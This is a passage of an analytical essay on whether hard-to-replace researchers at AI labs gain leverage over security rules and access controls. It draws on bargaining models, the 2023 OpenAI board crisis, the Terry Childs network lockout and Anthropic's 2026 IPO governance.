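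No public report appears to describe when the Anthropic founders, Shazeer, Lin or the people who left OpenAI in 2024 lost access to their employers' systems, or whether any of them kept some access for a handover. The reports also don't mention whether a departing leader was the only person who could approve a release or administer a storage system. Any of these details would help to show whether a lab's bus factor was lower for access than for know-how.

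Outsiders can't tell from this silence whether something went wrong. Companies don't normally announce that they have closed an account, and describing who had which permissions could help an attacker. A lab that had struggled to take over someone's permissions would also have reason to keep quiet.

Even complete records of these departures would leave premise 4 largely untested. When someone resigns to join a competitor, the lab has an obvious reason to end their access, and nobody can argue that they still need it. It is harder to decide whether to reduce the access of a senior researcher who stays but whose permissions have grown beyond what the job requires. If managers leave those permissions alone, journalists are unlikely to hear about it.

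## Bargaining power from being hard to replace

Researchers who are hard to replace can benefit without leaving a lab, because managers who expect a resignation to be expensive may offer more, or tolerate more, to prevent one. Premise 5, that key people have leverage over the rules meant to bind them, depends on where this bargaining power comes from and whether anyone would use it to escape a rule instead of asking for more money.

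### Why some departments get their way

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) argues that a department gains power when it copes with uncertainty for other departments, when it is hard to replace, and when much of the organisation's other work depends on it.

A researcher who can rescue failing training runs has bargaining power because runs fail unpredictably, few people can fix them, and an expensive cluster sits idle in the meantime. The only person who understands an abandoned product may be just as hard to replace but has little power, because nobody else's work depends on it.

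Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) that the idea came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had suggested that people gain power by controlling areas of uncertainty. Hickson's team tested its version in small breweries and packaging factories, all with the same simple set of departments, and he reports clear results. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) found partial support for a modified version, using questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities. The theory is about departments, which rarely leave an organization, so applying it to one researcher is an extrapolation.

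### Skill that an employer can't own

Economists start from the fact that people can always take their skills with them. Hart and Moore (1991), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, describe an entrepreneur who borrows for a project that needs his skill. If he breaks the contract, the lender can seize the project's equipment but can't seize his skill or force him to work.

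Suppose a project earns 10 in each period and its equipment is worth nothing without the borrower. For one period, he can credibly promise to repay 8 and keep 2, because the lender can seize the whole 10 if he refuses to pay. But he can't credibly promise the same for two periods. After paying the first 8, he could quit at the start of the second period, leaving the lender with useless equipment, and offer to return for a larger share. In Hart and Moore's model, he would raise his share from 2 to 5. Lenders who expect this lend less, so some profitable projects go unfunded.

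An AI lab is in much the same position as the lender in Hart and Moore's model. It owns the computing cluster, the code and the model weights, but not the researcher's ability to get good results from them. Hart and Moore note that the lender might bring in a new entrepreneur, in which case the equipment is worth what it earns after paying that person's wages. The original entrepreneur therefore has less bargaining power when a good successor is available. The entrepreneur in the model can earn nothing without the equipment, whereas a leading AI researcher can work on a rival's cluster.

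Economists call this a hold-up problem. One side spends money that will pay off only if the other keeps cooperating, and the other can then demand better terms. A lab is most exposed halfway through a training run, when it has already spent much of the budget. Employees can be exposed too, as Idris is in the earlier example, because a lab can underpay someone whose knowledge is worth little elsewhere.

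### A worked bargain

Suppose a lab's work is worth 100 a year if a certain expert stays and 40 if the expert leaves, before the lab pays the expert anything. The expert could earn 10 elsewhere. If they part, the lab has 40 and the expert has 10, or 50 between them. If they stay together they have 100, so they gain 50 by continuing. Economists call this gain the surplus. Assume that the two sides split it equally. The expert then gets 10 plus 25, which is 35, and the lab keeps 65. The general formula is:

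expert's pay = ½ × (value with the expert − value without the expert + outside offer)

Now suppose the lab trains a colleague to do much of the same work, so that the lab would produce 80 without the expert. The surplus shrinks to 10 and the expert's pay falls to 15. The expert is as skilled as before and the lab still produces 100, but the expert has much less bargaining power because the lab would lose less if they left.

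| Situation | Lab's value without the expert | Outside offer | Surplus | Expert gets | Lab keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expert can do the work | 40 | 10 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| The lab has trained a colleague | 80 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| No trained colleague, and a rival offers 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| No trained colleague, and a rival offers 70 | 40 | 70 | None | 70, from the rival | 40 |
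| Trained colleague, and a rival offers 30 | 80 | 30 | None | 30, from the rival | 80 |

Without a trained colleague, the lab would lose 60 if the expert left, so it won't pay more than that to keep them. If a rival offers more than 60, the expert leaves. Training a colleague lowers the limit to 20, so the lab would now let the expert go to a rival offering 30, an offer it would previously have beaten, and would still have 80 afterwards. A lab that spreads its know-how may therefore lose more of its experts, but each loss would hurt it less.

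If the expert could quit mid-run, leaving the lab with 20 instead of 40, the formula gives 45. The lab's position would improve again as soon as the run finished, so the expert would do best to make any demands during the run.

The equal split is only an assumption. In another common model, an outside offer affects pay only if the expert would accept it. Before the lab trains a colleague, the expert would turn down the offer of 10 and get 30, half of the 60 that the lab stands to lose. After the training, pay falls to 10. These amounts differ from the earlier ones, but the expert still loses most of the bargaining power once somebody else can do the job.

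### Why an expert might not want to teach

In the example, the expert loses 20 by training a colleague, and the lab gains 20. This gives the expert a good reason to teach slowly, and compensating the expert for the loss would use up the lab's entire gain.

The calculation changes if the expert might leave anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the expert will take the outside job for family reasons. Training then gains the lab 22 on average, because it also protects the lab if the expert leaves, and costs the expert 18. A bonus of 20 would leave both better off, but the expert would want it in advance, since the lab would have much less reason to pay once the training was over.

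Crozier saw something similar in the factories of France's state tobacco monopoly, which he studied from 1956. Kuty (1997) retells the case in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*. The monopoly ran 14 factories by detailed rules from Paris, which fixed the production quotas, the hiring and who filled in for an absent worker. A workshop had 60 to 120 production workers, mostly women, and about a dozen maintenance workers. If output fell below 85% of the quota, the production workers lost pay, even when a machine had broken down.

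The rules could not cover when a machine would break or how long a repair should take. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so the production workers' pay depended on them. The maintenance workers hid the machine plans and taught one another repair techniques only on the job. They also led the unions. Their relations with the supervisors were openly hostile, and a third of the supervisors refused to answer a question about the maintenance workers' competence.

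The maintenance workers' power came both from knowledge that most others lacked and from regulations that reserved repairs for them. Some supervisors might have been able to do the repairs, but the maintenance workers objected strongly if anyone else tried.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book, Crozier concluded that experts whose work can't be reduced to rules become more independent as their organisation regulates everyone else more tightly. If that is right, a lab that adds strict procedures around one irreplaceable troubleshooter could increase that person's power. But the maintenance workers Crozier studied were unionised public employees in a monopoly, and a lab has options that their factory directors lacked, such as choosing whom to hire and setting their pay.

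None of this has to be deliberate. Musselin (2024) explains in *Michel Crozier* that Crozier reconstructed the strategies he described from people's behaviour, and that those people were rarely conscious of them. A busy researcher who always finds a reason to put off writing documentation may not be thinking about pay at all.

Researchers have also studied knowledge hiding, in which someone deliberately withholds knowledge that a colleague has asked for. In 2012 the management scholar Catherine Connelly and three colleagues distinguished between playing dumb, giving an evasive or incomplete answer, and giving a reason, possibly a true one, for not sharing the information. At an AI lab with need-to-know rules, a manager may find it hard to tell whether a researcher is withholding information to keep a secret or to protect their own position.

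Connelly and her colleagues found that people were more likely to hide knowledge from colleagues they distrusted, which is a different motive from bargaining over pay. Later work by Matej Černe and others found that people who hid knowledge tended to be less creative, apparently because their colleagues hid things in return. These studies are better evidence that hiding is common than that experts do it to stay indispensable. Experts also have reasons to teach, because they need a successor if they want to move to a more interesting project, and other employers value a reputation for training good people.

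### Exemptions as a form of pay

An expert can take a share of the surplus in forms other than money. Axios reports that top AI researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. An expert could also bargain for exemption from a security rule they find irritating.

Suppose a rule requires a second person to review every change the expert makes to the training code, and the expert would give up 6 a year to avoid this. Without the rule, the lab would expect to lose an extra 2 a year through mistakes and theft. People outside the lab, who have no say in the deal, would expect to lose 30 because someone might steal or sabotage a dangerous model. The lab and the expert together gain 4 by dropping the rule. If they split that equally, the expert's pay falls from 35 to 31 and each is 2 better off.

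The deal would make sense even if the expert were easy to replace. If the lab had trained a colleague, it could cut the expert's pay from 15 to 11, and each side would again gain 2. The deal works because the lab bears so little of the harm. Legal liability that raised the lab's own expected loss above 6 would end the deal with or without a trained colleague.

Being hard to replace matters when the lab would prefer to keep the rule. Suppose dropping the review would cost the lab 10 a year. A lab with no limit on pay would keep the review and pay the expert 35, leaving itself 65. But the lab may be short of cash, or its pay scale may stop at 30 because colleagues would resent anything higher. It could then drop the review to make up the difference. That would leave it with 60, which is less than 65 but much more than the 40 it would have if the expert left. With a trained colleague, the expert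 could bargain for only 15, which is within the pay scale, so the lab would have no reason to weaken the rule.

Premise 5 is therefore most plausible at a lab that can't pay what its experts could demand, or for a researcher who cares more about the rule than about money. It's less plausible at a rich lab that takes its losses from poor security seriously. No public report appears to document a researcher at a frontier lab giving up pay or threatening to leave to get an exemption from a security rule. Such deals would be easy to keep quiet, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

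### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known case of AI staff using a threat to leave was a dispute over who should run OpenAI. On Friday 17 November 2023, the company's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI's managers learned of this from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By the end of the day Greg Brockman, the president, had resigned, along with three senior researchers and dozens of other staff. The NZ Herald named the researchers as Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry.

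The directors did not give way, and on Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team, which the three researchers were to join. On Monday OpenAI's staff sent the board an open letter. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reports that employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned, and that Microsoft promised them jobs.

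About 500 OpenAI employees initially signed the threat to quit unless the board resigned, and more than 700 of roughly 770 had signed by Monday afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97% (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). They included Mira Murati, who had just been interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, who sat on the board that had dismissed Altman (Zahn, *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, 2023). Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a largely new board. Writing in Fortune that Friday, Hetzner (2023) called the drama over, "or at least paused".

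The bargaining model helps explain why the letter was so powerful. OpenAI could have managed without almost any one of the 747 people who signed, but losing all of them would have left it with 23 employees and very little value. Microsoft's promise of jobs meant they would not be out of work if the board refused. Signing also carried little risk, because nobody had to resign unless the directors held out, and each new signature made it harder to punish anyone for signing.

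The threat from the most senior researchers was not enough by itself to make the board give in. The directors lost Pachocki, who had led the work on GPT-4, on the first day and still appointed a new chief executive two days later. They were still holding out when nearly the whole staff had signed. This suggests a few valuable people had less power over the board than premise 5 might suggest, although Pachocki and the others may have encouraged many colleagues to sign.

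The effect of the staff's threat is hard to isolate because investors were also trying to get rid of the board. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI and a plan to hire its people. Press reports at the time said that employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and that the crisis put the sale at risk. Many staff may have signed the letter to protect that money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because their colleagues were signing. The directors might have given in to the investors even if fewer employees had objected.

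A board's power to dismiss a chief executive is a form of oversight, and OpenAI's staff helped reverse their board's use of it within five days. This is strong evidence that staff have leverage over controls when they act together, but it is little evidence about one expert's leverage over a security rule. An expert who wanted to skip code review would ask in private, without the support of hundreds of colleagues or a major investor, and the lab could refuse and lose one person. But a manager could agree to a small private request without publicly losing authority, so a single expert might need far less leverage than the OpenAI staff did.

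### What limits the threat to leave

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares or similar rights that vest over several years, so employees come to own them gradually. This makes leaving more expensive, because anyone who leaves early forfeits whatever has not yet vested.

Suppose the expert in the example, with no trained colleague, has an offer of 50 from a rival and would forfeit shares worth 20 by accepting it. Leaving would cost the expert 20 and save the lab 20, so the new pay the expert could bargain for falls from 55 to 35. Total pay is still 55, including the 20 the lab has already promised. A rival that offered 70 would still hire the expert away. Vesting can keep the lab from paying twice for the same person, but it doesn't make the person easier to replace.

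Shares can also give an employer power over people who have already left. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's exit papers had threatened to cancel even the vested shares of leavers who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms. When a company goes public, staff can sell their vested shares freely, so they can more easily afford to leave. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company goes public.

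Notice periods give the lab time to prepare for a departure. Most employees in California can leave without notice unless their contract requires it. British employees who have worked for at least a month must give at least a week's notice, and senior staff often agree to several months. Employers can tell them to stay at home on full pay during this time, which is known as garden leave. This delays their move to a rival, but the lab loses their work immediately.

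The law on non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a competitor after they leave, differs sharply between California and England. California treats nearly all such clauses as void, with an exception for people who sell a business. That exception could matter to a founder whose start-up a larger lab buys. English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Britain's government said in 2023 that it would limit these clauses to three months, but it lost office in 2024 without passing a law. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some of its British staff and paid them while the clauses applied.

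In the model, such a clause reduces the outside offer. If it cut the offer from 50 to 10, the expert's pay would fall from 55 to 35. A researcher in London may therefore have less bargaining power than an equally skilled one in San Francisco. But if the Londoner leaves anyway, the lab still has nobody who can do the work.

Trade-secret law applies in both places. It forbids people from taking an employer's confidential recipes or files to a competitor but lets them use their general skill. Employers can also sue the company that hires them. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, accused a former engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of taking thousands of files before joining Uber. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, which now employs more than 400 former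 Apple staff. Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates.

Lawsuits like these make a recruit less valuable to a rival that mainly wants another lab's secret recipe. They do much less to limit a researcher whose value lies in skills that are hard to write down, such as taste or diagnosing failed runs, because the lab that sues would have to identify a specific secret and show that someone had misused it. A California court ruled in 2002 that an employer can't stop someone from taking a new job merely because they would inevitably use its secrets there.

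Neither Californian nor English courts will order an employee to work. Vesting schedules, notice periods and non-competes can discourage resignations, but a researcher who stays can still work slowly, withhold advice or refuse to train a successor. A lab that relies on these terms pays less to keep its expert but still depends on having one.

Some researchers expect their expertise to command a premium for only a short time, according to Axios, because AI systems may eventually do more of the work of improving AI. If they are right, the lab's value without any one expert will rise, just as it does when the lab trains a colleague. An expert who expects this has a reason to bargain hard now.

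## Why broad access is hard to take away

A researcher can keep broad access to a lab's systems without ever bargaining for it. The lab may have granted the access early and never reviewed it, managers may decide that restricting it would slow the work or make the person leave, or the person may outrank whoever would have to impose the restriction. Premise 4, that the cost of replacing key people makes their access hard to revoke, explains only some of these cases.

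How hard someone is to replace directly affects only what a lab would lose by taking away their access. Even if a lab trained a successor for every key researcher, a founder could still have an old password that nobody dares to cancel.

### Permissions that nobody reviews

A lab can find out how many old permissions remain only out of habit by asking staff to give up the ones they no longer use. If most staff agree at once, the obstacle was habit, not the difficulty of removing access or a lack of authority to do it.

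Regular reviews don't always remove unneeded access. A manager reviewing several hundred permissions may approve them all, because removing one could soon break something, while keeping one has no visible consequence. Expiry dates make removal the default, for example by ending every permission after 90 days unless its holder renews it. The lab would need a quick way to renew, since a permission that lapsed during a training run could delay urgent repairs. Expiry dates also wouldn't stop senior people from renewing permissions they don't need.

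### Weighing a restriction against a resignation

When a researcher does use the access, the lab has to compare the risk it would avoid with the work it might lose. The comparison fits in one line. The lab should restrict access if

f × p × H > c + r × L

- p is the chance that someone misuses the access in a given year.
- H is the harm that misuse would do.
- f is the share of that risk that the restriction removes.
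- c is the yearly friction, meaning the cost of slower work.
- r is the added chance that the person leaves because of the restriction.
- L is what the lab loses if they leave.

The chance of misuse covers more than the researcher's own intentions. A thief might use their password, or somebody might threaten their family.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the yearly chance of misuse is 0.5% and the harm to the lab would be $10 billion. The expected harm is then $50 million a year, and restricting access in a way that removes 60% of the risk is worth $30 million. Suppose the restriction also costs $5 million a year in slower work and adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing a researcher whose departure would cost $1 billion. The added expected loss is $50 million, so the restriction costs $55 million in total, more than it is worth, and the lab leaves access as it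 is.

| Invented case | Benefit of restricting | Cost of restricting | Does the lab restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure would cost $1bn | $30m | $55m | No |
| Departure would cost $300m | $30m | $20m | Yes |
| Departure would cost $1bn, and the lab counts $100bn of harm to society | $300m | $55m | Yes |
| Departure would cost $1bn, and the lab only adds close monitoring | $10m | $6m | Yes |

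If the departure would cost only $300 million, the cost of restricting access falls to $20 million and the lab goes ahead. The researcher is as likely to misuse the access as before, but the lab would lose less if they left. With these figures, the lab restricts access when a departure would cost less than $500 million, so the methods for spreading know-how in the next section also affect security.

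The third case includes the harm to everyone, not only to the lab. If a stolen or sabotaged model would do $100 billion of damage to society, the restriction is worth $300 million a year, more than five times its cost. A lab that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage will still refuse the restriction until the law makes it expect to pay a little over $18 billion.

The lab can also reduce the risk without taking the access away. It could let the researcher keep working as before but record everything they do and have someone check the records. This might remove only 20% of the risk, which is worth $10 million. It would also cause little irritation, adding perhaps 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a resignation. That is an expected loss of $5 million, and running the monitoring costs another $1 million a year, for a total of $6 million. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile even when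 a full restriction isn't. If a departure would cost only $300 million, however, the full restriction leaves the lab $10 million better off and monitoring only $7.5 million. A lab that depends heavily on a researcher can still impose some control, but it will tend to choose a weaker one.

The comparison covers a single year, which makes restrictions look worse than they are. If the researcher resigns over a new rule, they will probably do so soon after it arrives, so the lab loses the $1 billion once, while the protection continues every year. Over three years the benefit in the first case is about $90 million, against $15 million of friction and $50 million for the added risk of departure. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's model would leave the access alone, while an owner looking three years ahead would restrict it.

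The chance of misuse is the hardest figure to estimate, because managers usually know the researcher and may find the idea absurd. If a manager puts the chance at 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the restriction seems to be worth only $3 million, less than the cost of the friction it causes. The manager would then leave the access alone even if replacing the researcher cost nothing. A clean record is poor evidence that the manager is right, because a lab with 20 such researchers, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of an incident, has about a 60% chance of going five years without one.

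Restricting access can also make misuse more likely, because some people will resent it. The restriction then removes less risk than expected, and may even increase risk for a while. Cutting access abruptly may be safer than announcing the cut a month ahead.

### San Francisco's locked network

The best-documented case of an organisation failing to take back one employee's access is that of Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in the city government department that ran San Francisco's computer network. *People v. Childs* (Reardon, 2013), the California appeal court's opinion upholding his conviction, describes the case.

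In 2005 the department assigned Childs to build FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that would connect most of the city's offices. He had lobbied to do the work himself instead of leaving it to Cisco, whose equipment the network used. At first every network engineer could see the network's settings, and Childs's assistant, Glacier Ybanez, had the administrator's password. Ybanez then spent many months on another assignment while Childs worked on FiberWAN alone. When Ybanez returned in the spring of 2007, the old password no longer worked, and the backup copies of the settings were no longer on the server that colleagues could access. Childs refused to give him the new password because he thought Ybanez might pass it on to management.

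Their manager, Herbert Tong, discovered this in May 2007, when a city department couldn't reach a state database, Childs was away without his phone or laptop, and Ybanez had no access. Tong understood that the network now depended on one person, but chose not to confront Childs. He was under pressure to finish FiberWAN, Childs was working hard on it, and Tong feared that he would retaliate by doing less. Tong hoped that the work would be finished in six to nine months and that Childs could then move to another project.

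Tong had in effect weighed the rule's benefits against its drawbacks and judged the restriction too burdensome. He also thought the risk was small, because he believed that Childs would never harm a network that reflected his own skill and that a standard recovery feature would let a new administrator set a new password. When Childs took a long absence, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to show that he hadn't used them.

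The recovery feature soon stopped being a safeguard. In December 2007, a power cut exposed a problem with how Childs had stored one department's settings, and he then turned the feature off on every department's equipment, with Tong's agreement. Without Tong's knowledge, he also kept the main devices' settings only in temporary memory, where a power failure or an attempt to recover the password would have wiped them. Childs could now do more harm, but his manager was still relying on the old estimate.

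In February 2008 Tong told Childs to give Ybanez access, and Childs refused. Tong then asked for the passwords himself, and Childs refused again, claiming that only he could run the network. By then Tong had changed his mind about the arrangement. The network was nearly finished, so he had less to lose by upsetting Childs, who was also becoming less predictable. Tong asked Cisco for help and told the department's chief operating officer that they needed to make a decision. In May, after staff heard about possible layoffs, Childs told a colleague that he wasn't worried and that he had "the keys to the kingdom."

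Managers decided to reassign him after an angry confrontation in June with a new security manager, who had come to inventory the equipment. On 9 July they asked him for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, then gave them passwords that didn't work. The city suspended him, and police arrested him three days later. On 21 July, through his lawyer, he gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom.

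FiberWAN kept running, but for twelve days nobody at the city could repair it, change it or add departments to it. Technicians postponed planned work on a building's power supply for fear of erasing the settings. The city paid consultants $646,000 and used staff time worth $220,000. A jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorised user, and the court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to repay nearly $1.5 million. He conceded that he might owe $380,000 for the lockout but disputed the $1.1 million the city spent afterwards on new security, according to Courthouse News. The appeal court rejected that argument.

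Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. The prosecution pointed out that he hadn't given this reason when he refused to hand over the passwords. An opinion upholding a conviction takes the facts as the jury found them, so it may be harder on Childs than a neutral history would be.

Childs claimed that nobody else could do his job, but within days of getting the passwords back, the department was running FiberWAN as a team. His colleagues had lacked access far more than know-how. Tong outranked Childs but could not enforce his authority without a second administrator who could close Childs's account.

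Waiting also made the problem worse. In May 2007 the recovery feature still worked, and Tong might have used it to regain control. By the time he had less to lose from a confrontation, Childs had disabled the feature. An AI lab takes a similar risk if it waits until the current training run ends to restrict a researcher's access, especially if the researcher administers the systems that would enforce the restriction.

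The case is weak evidence of how often this happens. A prosecution witness estimated that fewer than 0.1% of Cisco networks worldwide ever needed the kind of intervention that FiberWAN did. San Francisco also employed few network engineers compared with a frontier lab, which has more administrators and may rent its machines from a cloud company that can help it regain access. But the city recovered quickly because other people could run an ordinary network, and a lab may not have other people who can run its training system.

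### How labs describe their insiders

Most published security advice for AI labs focuses on theft of the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* advises labs to keep every copy on a small number of closely monitored systems, cut the number of people authorised to reach them, and run programmes to detect insider threats. Much of the cut in access should be easy. If 200 people could open the weights and only 20 needed to, the lab could revoke access for the other 180 with little risk that any of them would leave. Decisions about the remaining 20 are harder, because their work depends on the access and some of them may be hard to replace.

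Anthropic's treatment of this last group has been controversial. Its published rules for handling dangerous models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a security standard called AI Safety Level 3. In May 2025, about a week before applying the standard to Claude Opus 4, the company revised the list of attackers the standard had to withstand, leaving out "sophisticated insiders". These were employees who had, or could ask for, access to systems that process model weights. The standard still covered theft by other employees.

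Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that outsiders didn't know how many employees could get such access, and so couldn't tell whether the exception was small. He also criticised the company for weakening the requirement just before it had to meet it. His first objection has some force, because an exception for everyone who can request access could cover much of a research staff.

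The exception limited what Anthropic promised to withstand, but the company still had controls on these employees. When Anthropic announced that it had put the standard into effect, it said that it used more than 100 security controls. These included dual authorisation for access to the weights, which applies to the employees the revised standard left out. A company can honestly say that a control makes theft harder without promising that it would stop a determined expert. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy, so the 2025 exception may no longer describe its rules.

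Anthropic returned to the subject in October 2026, in the registration statement for its initial public offering. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company named insiders with access to its systems among those who might steal its data. It also warned that people might get jobs there under false identities, and that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive information.

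The general warning covers a trusted senior researcher, but the two examples describe an impostor and a victim of pressure. Better hiring checks would help against impostors, and might have revealed Childs's undisclosed convictions to San Francisco, but they wouldn't help with someone who joined honestly ten years ago and has collected permissions ever since. Companies going public list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is or what it does about the problem.

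### Seven founders with a majority of the votes

A restriction can be well worth its cost to a lab and still not happen, because the people who make the lab's decisions have different interests. A head of security who cuts a founder's access may save the lab millions in expected harm, but gets none of that money and risks a quarrel with their own boss. Banerjee and Aarne describe this obstacle when they warn that senior leaders can override security controls. It applies whether or not the leader is hard to replace.

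Anthropic's IPO made the founders' formal authority unusually visible. The cover of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". Founder LLC, a company set up by the co-founders, holds a single Class F share, which gives no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Its seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority decides how the share votes, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

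The founders don't control the board, however. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds another special share that lets it elect most of the directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three. With 50.1%, the founders can fill those three seats on their own.

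The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the filing, found that the first draft had no founder share and left control with the trust. The founders got their votes through a deliberate choice shortly before the sale, whereas a permission outlives its purpose by accident.

Anthropic's stated reason is that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Supporters can point out that shareholders who want faster growth can't force Anthropic to release a model early or spend less on security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report, contrasts the arrangement with SpaceX, whose IPO concentrated power in Elon Musk. Supporters can also note that Anthropic's votes are shared among seven people who have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, and that the trust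 limits their power, since they would have only a minority of the board even if they won every general vote.

Critics can answer that the mission protects the public only as long as the founders judge it well. Public shareholders can't outvote them however badly they do. Anthropic warned that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure makes it harder to remove directors or carry out an unwanted takeover, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays CNBC's reporting. The trust isn't a perfect answer either, since its existing trustees appoint new ones. In June, before the founder share became public, Fortune (2026) described a paper that warned of the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who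 chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The paper warned that such guardians may hurt both investors and the mission.

The structure protects Anthropic's security rules from impatient investors, who might see a second approver as a waste of time, but does little to protect those rules from the founders. A security engineer who wanted to reduce a founder's access would be asking managers whose chain of command ends with Dario Amodei, also a founder. The trust can't intervene directly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can elect and remove its own directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

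The directors the trust elects are a majority of the board, so they could still order a restriction, and the founders' votes alone wouldn't stop them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get their own class of share, which votes only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, a founder in a serious dispute would need the staff's support, and the letter that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed in 2023 suggests that a popular leader might get it.

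Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two directors who aren't founders, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Such a committee could hear an appeal from a security chief who had failed to persuade the founders. There appears to be no public information on whether it may rule on an individual's access. There is also no public report of a dispute at Anthropic over a founder's permissions.

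### As the founders leave

The founder share has no expiry date, so its power depends on how many of its seven members remain. If one leaves or abstains, the other six can tie. If the members can't agree, the share votes in proportion to everybody else's votes, which in effect leaves the decision to the other shareholders. The Legal 500's lawyer had not expected that rule.

Once most of the founders have gone, the Class F share disappears. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board would then split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the board in any year, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, and sees it more as a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

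None of these arrangements changed before the listing. Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November to add its third-quarter results, and again on 17 November (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The next day the US Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Nasdaq trading began on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the same voting figures for that day, and Zinner found them in the final prospectus too.

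### Votes, access and know-how

Reports on the IPO often describe the founders as controlling Anthropic. They do control most shareholder votes, but voting for directors is separate from having access to the model weights.

| Source of power | What it lets someone do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Elect directors and decide questions put to shareholders | Leaving the group that holds the share, or the end of the share itself |
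| Rank | Give orders and approve exceptions to rules | Dismissal or demotion |
| Access | Read or change the lab's systems | An administrator who closes the account |
| Know-how | Do work that others can't, and bargain over it | Colleagues learning the same skills |

The founders have equal votes in Founder LLC but very different jobs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Brown as chief compute officer, Kaplan as chief science officer and McCandlish as chief architect, while Clark leads the Anthropic Institute. Someone in Clark's job has a less obvious need for access to the training systems than a chief architect does. Benjamin Mann, who joined in January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member of Founder LLC, so he has no say over the Class F share, whatever he knows about training models.

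These differences affect which obstacle a lab faces. An executive who no longer trains models may be hard to replace as a leader, but removing their access to the weights would not slow any experiments. If they keep that access, the reason is habit or authority. A manager is entitled to restrict the access of a specialist who has no vote or senior title, but may decide, as Tong did, to wait until the project is finished.

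Authority is hardest to overcome when the same person has all four kinds of power. A founder who runs the training team could approve an exception for themselves, and colleagues who objected would risk both angering their boss and losing their boss's skill. The lab could settle part of this before a dispute by letting the security team suspend anyone's access immediately, including a founder's, and requiring two people outside that person's chain of command to restore it. A mistaken suspension would last a few days at most, and the security team wouldn't need permission from the person it was worried about.

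## Documentation, successor training and shared access

A lab that suspends a key researcher's access still needs somebody who can do the work. Premise 6 is that the lab can prepare a replacement through documentation, training and shared work. When this succeeds, restrictions also become easier to impose, because the lab loses less if the researcher resigns over them.

### Ways of passing on know-how

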